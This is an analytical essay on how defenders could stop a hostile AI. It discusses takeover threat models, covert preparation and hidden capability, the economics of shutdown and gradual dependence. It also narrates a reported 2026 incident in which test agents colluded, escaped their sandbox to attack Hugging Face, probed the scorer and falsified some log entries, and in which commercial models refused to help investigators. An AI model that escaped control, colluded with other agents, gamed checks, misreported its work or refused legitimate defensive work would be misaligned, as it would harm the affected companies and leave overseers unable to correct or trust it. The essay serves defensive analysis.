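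The hardest assets to attack would be those that ordinary people rely on. For more than a year, the United States and its allies mostly avoided bombing the tanker trucks that carried Islamic State's oil, partly because the drivers were civilians. In November 2015 American aircraft dropped leaflets telling drivers to run, then destroyed more than 100 trucks. The warning let the drivers get away from the trucks before the attack. Attackers couldn't separate civilians from their targets in Mosul, where thousands of civilians died in the battle to retake the city, or in the last months of the war in Sri Lanka, when as many as 40,000 may have died, according to a UN panel.

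A data centre that runs an AI's programs and also stores a hospital's records is a similar target, and it would be even harder to strike if society depended on the AI itself. Hetzscholdt proposes making an AI's access to money, computers, networks and passwords separately revocable, so that people don't have to rely on a single off switch. The hospital could also prepare by keeping a copy of its records in another building and practising the changeover. If it could change over in an hour, the operator could turn off the AI's machines that day. Otherwise somebody would have to decide whether stopping the AI was worth the harm to the patients.

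## Can an AI stop defenders from changing the contest?

Switching off an AI that runs in the same data centre as a hospital's records is easier if the hospital keeps a second copy elsewhere, but somebody still has to decide to do it. To move a contest into a domain where the AI is weak, defenders have to know that the contest has begun, agree on a response, carry it out in time and accept the harm it causes. An AI that prevents any one of these steps may never have to fight where it is weak.

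The defenders' response therefore follows the weakest-link rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the four conditions, and so a 41% chance of meeting them all. In the earlier example, the AI had a 90% chance of winning in computer networks and a 20% chance in physical force. If the defenders force the physical contest 41% of the time, the AI wins 61% of the time overall. If their chance of meeting each condition rises to 90%, the AI's overall chance falls to 44%.

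The conditions aren't really independent. An early warning gives defenders more time, for example, and a cheap response is easier to agree on.

### How many ways could an AI win?

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people to overpower them. He estimated that the computers used to train the first AI of roughly human ability could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. A population that large could do research, earn money and recruit human allies. Once it controlled property that people couldn't shut down, it might build enough military strength to win.

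Karnofsky had in mind an AI about as capable as a person at most things. Having many copies would help a lopsided AI less, because they would all share its weaknesses.

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the AI's intelligence. They expect a superhuman AI to find methods that nobody has thought of, and to keep quiet until it is nearly certain to win. If they are right, defenders would gain little from preparing to notice and resist a takeover, because the AI would plan around those preparations.

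The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger seriously too, but he has pointed out how much the usual argument relies on takeover being easy. In a simplified version of his framework, an AI that weighs its options rationally tries to take over only if

$$pS + (1-p)F > B.$$

Here $p$ is the AI's chance of success, $S$ is how much it values success, $F$ is how much it values the result of a failed attempt, and $B$ is the best it can get by behaving well. If $S = 100$, $F = 0$ and $B = 60$, the AI needs a better than 60% chance. It would make the attempt in the first example above, where its chance was 61%, but not in the second, where it was 44%. If it considered failure a disaster, with $F = -100$, it would need a better than 80% chance.

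If $p$ is close to one, the AI hardly has to consider failure, and even a mild preference for being in charge is enough to make it try to take power. Carlsmith argues that the usual case for alarm assumes something like this, and also that the AI has many routes to power. With many routes, training it not to lie or kill might not protect anyone, because it could look for a route that technically involved neither. Suppose training has an independent 90% chance of closing each route. If there are two routes, it has an 81% chance of closing both, but if there are 20, it has only a 12% chance of closing them all.

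A lopsided AI has fewer routes than one that is superhuman at everything, so Carlsmith's point applies especially strongly to it. But defenders may not be able to count the routes, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people could not list the most dangerous ones.

Some critics on internet forums doubt that an AI with different values would want a violent takeover at all. One observed that people already live among billions of others who don't fully share their values, and hardly any of those others try to conquer them. A possible explanation, based on Carlsmith's formula, is that most people would have almost no chance of taking over the world and can live fairly well without it. An AI might start in the same position but leave it as its abilities grew and $p$ rose.

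### Hiding the preparations

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an AI takeover in stages, including one he called covert preparation. In this stage, the AI pretends to be cooperative and hides how capable it has become while it gathers resources and works out a plan. It acts openly only when it is strong enough not to need secrecy. If this works, defenders learn about the contest only after the AI has gained a decisive strategic advantage, when they can no longer change the contest.

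But hiding for a long time is a demanding skill in itself, and an AI that is superhuman at hacking may be mediocre at it. The AI has to predict what will make people suspicious, which requires understanding people as well as computers. It also has to do badly on some tests without seeming to do so on purpose, and every copy has to keep up the same act.

The AI also has to stay hidden until it is ready to strike. If it has an independent 5% chance of exposing itself each month, it has a 74% chance of staying hidden for six months and a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years. A lopsided AI would probably need longer than a more evenly skilled one, because it would have to make up for its weaknesses first. Humans who knowingly helped it would make secrecy harder still. If each of 50 helpers had an independent 1% chance per month of talking to the police, there would be only about a 5% chance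 that all 50 stayed silent for six months.

These calculations assume that somebody is watching and will understand what they see. A real case from July 2026 gives reason to doubt that.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran thousands of copies as agents, which work through a task without supervision, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

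Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and began leaving messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and data.

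Most of the agents were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they hadn't found in the intended way. The scorer made no such check, so the answers they had already worked out would have passed. This shared mistake led hundreds of copies to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test, though none of them were trying to take over anything.

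In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, some showed something closer to power-seeking. An AI tool that sorted their reasons found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 66 had a more general interest in useful computers or passwords, though the investigators had no time to check its work closely. Even the agents with this broader interest wanted the extra access for the sake of a test.

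The table sets what the agents did beside what people did, mostly according to OpenAI's own account.

| Dates in 2026 | The agents | The defenders |
|---|---|---|
| June 26–27 | Gained control of a shared service in OpenAI's research network | OpenAI staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
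| July 8–10 | Reached the internet and found Hugging Face users' passwords there | No known response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed the attack and shut them out |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–21 | Got further into OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI got a new alert, connected its agents with the attack, stopped the tests and told the public |
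| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all remaining use of the main model |

OpenAI's staff knew on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, that agents were using the shared service to send each other messages. The person on call didn't think this justified stopping the test, and the leaders in charge of incidents didn't see why it mattered. On July 17 the company wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were the attackers.

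The agents had done little to bring this about. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often thought about getting past automatic checks but very rarely about deceiving people. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, and none did. So defenders can fail to recognize a contest even when their opponent makes little effort to hide it. An AI that was trying to stay hidden would presumably go undetected for longer.

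OpenAI could have stopped every test that looked odd, but that has a drawback too. If a rule like this caused one false alarm a month and a real attack came once in ten years, staff would stop 120 harmless tests for every dangerous one. After a few dozen false alarms, they would probably begin to ignore them.

Hugging Face did better. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security warnings detected the attack. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial AI models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Defenders who plan to use AI in an emergency need to check beforehand that it won't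 refuse to help.

Luck may also have helped. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 of the most important coordinators the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect some outside process ended the runs. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, the attack was already weakening.

Once OpenAI understood the situation, it could stop the agents, and they were in no position to resist because it owned the computers they ran on. It stopped the tests on July 20 and all use of the main model by July 25. Even so, on July 29 it found another version from the same family running with little traffic. OpenAI had overlooked this version on its own machines for several days, and governments would have a harder time searching other people's machines.

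The case also shows that an AI's scruples can rule out one method but not another, as Carlsmith feared. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but checked with the others first. Another vetoed the idea because it would be manipulating a person. The first agent accepted the veto, but the hacking continued.

This case is a poor guide to the chances of a takeover. Defenders would normally have a better chance of noticing such an attack, because OpenAI had left out the monitoring it uses for its public products, which it says would have recognized the attack as unsafe. But these agents were much easier opponents than an AI seeking control, because they had no long-term plan and no reason to resist a shutdown.

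The investigation also has limits, because people who have to learn about one AI from another may know less than they think. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of their records, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

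### Getting rivals to act together

Defenders who know about an attack may still disagree about what to do. Governments might suspect that a rival is exaggerating the danger to slow down their AI companies, or hope that somebody else will pay for the response.

The agents in July had less trouble with this. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding among them. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and over 90% of those already using the message board when the attack began soon joined in. Their cooperation was far from perfect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a proposal, then took their silence for consent. But they began working together within hours of finding each other, which competing governments can rarely do.

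Preventing agreement is easier for an AI than winning people over, at least if everyone has to take part. Take the earlier case in which ten governments must all shut down their share of an AI's computers, and suppose each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. All ten do it 35% of the time, and the AI can reduce that to zero by persuading one of them to refuse. If any seven are enough, they succeed 99% of the time, and still 95% of the time if one refuses. Defenders are therefore much safer if they stop an AI before it has spread so widely that they need everyone's help.

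The AI could also work through people. Karnofsky wrote that it could recruit allies with lies, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment after the takeover. He noted that if these allies legally owned the AI's buildings and computers, the authorities might struggle to recognize the danger or act on it.

One forum critic replied that leaders such as Napoleon won loyal followers partly through their presence and achievements, which an AI communicating by text or video would lack. A human figurehead could supply these, but the AI would then depend on that person. The argument is weaker for small favours than for an army, because an AI doesn't need anyone's loyalty to pay a lawyer to delay a court order.

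Experiments have shown that conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views, so an AI doesn't need a body to be persuasive. But an AI that campaigned openly against a shutdown would draw attention to itself, which might help defenders. It could instead argue openly for something that sounded harmless, such as keeping a popular service running until investigators had more evidence, without revealing its motive. A small shift in opinion might also decide a close vote.

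Persuading an official to ignore an attack would probably be much harder than changing a voter's mind about a policy. A minister deciding whether to shut down an AI would have advisers, other sources of information and a lot to lose. The defenders could also use persuasive AI to bring reluctant governments into an agreement. The evidence makes it plausible that an AI could delay a joint response, but there is much less evidence that it could talk people into surrendering.

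### Winning before anyone can respond

Defenders have enough time if they can notice an attack, agree on a response and carry it out before the AI has done something they can't undo. In July the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face was slower, but it could revoke the stolen passwords and rebuild the machines afterwards. The agents' speed would have mattered much more if they had done permanent damage.

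So how long defenders have to act depends on which irreversible acts the AI can take. Yudkowsky has suggested that it could order proteins by email, get an unsuspecting person to mix them, and use the result to build microscopic machines that kill everybody at once. In that case, defenders would have no time to act after the first visible sign.

A forum critic objected that developing new technology takes more than intelligence. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and new drugs need years of trials. An AI would have to run experiments too, because nobody has the data to simulate everything, and it couldn't be sure an untested weapon would work the first time. The critic thought even an AI far smarter than people would need years to build anything like Yudkowsky's machines.

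Some of those 15 years came from budgets, politics and safety rules that an AI could ignore, so its delay would probably be shorter than the F-35's. An AI might also not need a new technology, for instance if it used a disease that already exists. But the objection is especially good against a lopsided AI, which may be bad at laboratory work. The delay helps defenders only if they know what the AI is doing.

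Courts and legislatures work much more slowly than security teams. California began investigating OpenAI in September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco on November 16, four months after the attack. A coalition of 15 states had already asked OpenAI for more openness, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the rights of a whole community. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. He wants the court to order changes in how the company works,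 fine it, and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

OpenAI's spokesman responded that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court hasn't decided who is right. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and OpenAI's own account gives him some support. Around May 26, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, though an attack on another company would still have been harder to foresee.

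The lawsuit moves the contest from computer networks to law and targets the developer instead of the agents. It came too late to affect the July attack, but it could make the next one less likely if it leads AI companies to watch their tests more closely. A slow institution can still help against a fast opponent by acting between attacks, as long as the earlier attack warns people and leaves them able to respond. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR report's investigators called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

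### The price of switching it off

OpenAI's shutdown in July caused almost no disruption for other people. Only a small number of its staff used the main model, and the company's public products kept running. Switching off an AI that hospitals, banks and power companies relied on would be a much harder decision.

A simple calculation shows how dependence helps an AI to stay hidden. Suppose that letting a hostile AI continue would do harm $L$ and that switching off a suspected one costs $C$. Defenders who compare the two should act if they think the chance that it is hostile is greater than

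$$\frac{C}{L}.$$

If $L$ is 1,000 and $C$ is 10, a suspicion of 1% is enough to justify a shutdown. If society comes to rely on the AI so heavily that $C$ rises to 300, defenders need to be 30% sure, so the AI can arouse much more suspicion without giving them enough reason to shut it down. For a threat to everyone's lives, $L$ is so large that even a slight suspicion should be sufficient, but governments often don't reason this way about disasters that have never happened. The damage from a shutdown would be certain and immediate, and voters would know whom to blame.

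*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could become this dependent without any AI planning it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, governments and companies need people less and have less reason to do what the public wants. Competition can cause this without anyone choosing it, because a company that refuses to replace its staff loses business to one that does, and a country that refuses may fall behind its rivals. People could lose the practical ability to switch AI off long before they lose the legal right to do so.

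In this account, there may be no attack for defenders to notice and no moment at which the contest begins. A hostile AI would need to do little except be useful and wait. Some critics of takeover scenarios are less troubled by this because they think a lawful, peaceful rise of AI would be much better than a violent one, and perhaps not bad at all. That disagreement is about what people should want, and it doesn't affect the strategic point that people who changed their minds later might find it too expensive to go back.

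An AI could also create the dependence deliberately. In a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an escaped AI secretly releases a disease that causes cancer. People then give AI more computers and responsibility because they need its help to find treatments and replace the workers who have died. Their decision is reasonable given what they know, but it strengthens their attacker. The story is fictional and depends on the AI having considerable skill in biology.

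Defenders can do something about the tendency Kulveit and colleagues describe. Switching off one AI is much less disruptive than switching off all of them. If a bank can move its work from one company's model to another's in a day, it can drop a model that looks dangerous without stopping its work for long.

Replacing one model with another works only if the replacement is trustworthy. In July, agents running on two different OpenAI models worked together. On July 19, agents running on a third model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of a service in OpenAI's research network. The agents had not planned this together. So a bank that replaced a suspect model would also have to remove whatever the old one had left on its computers before giving the new one access.
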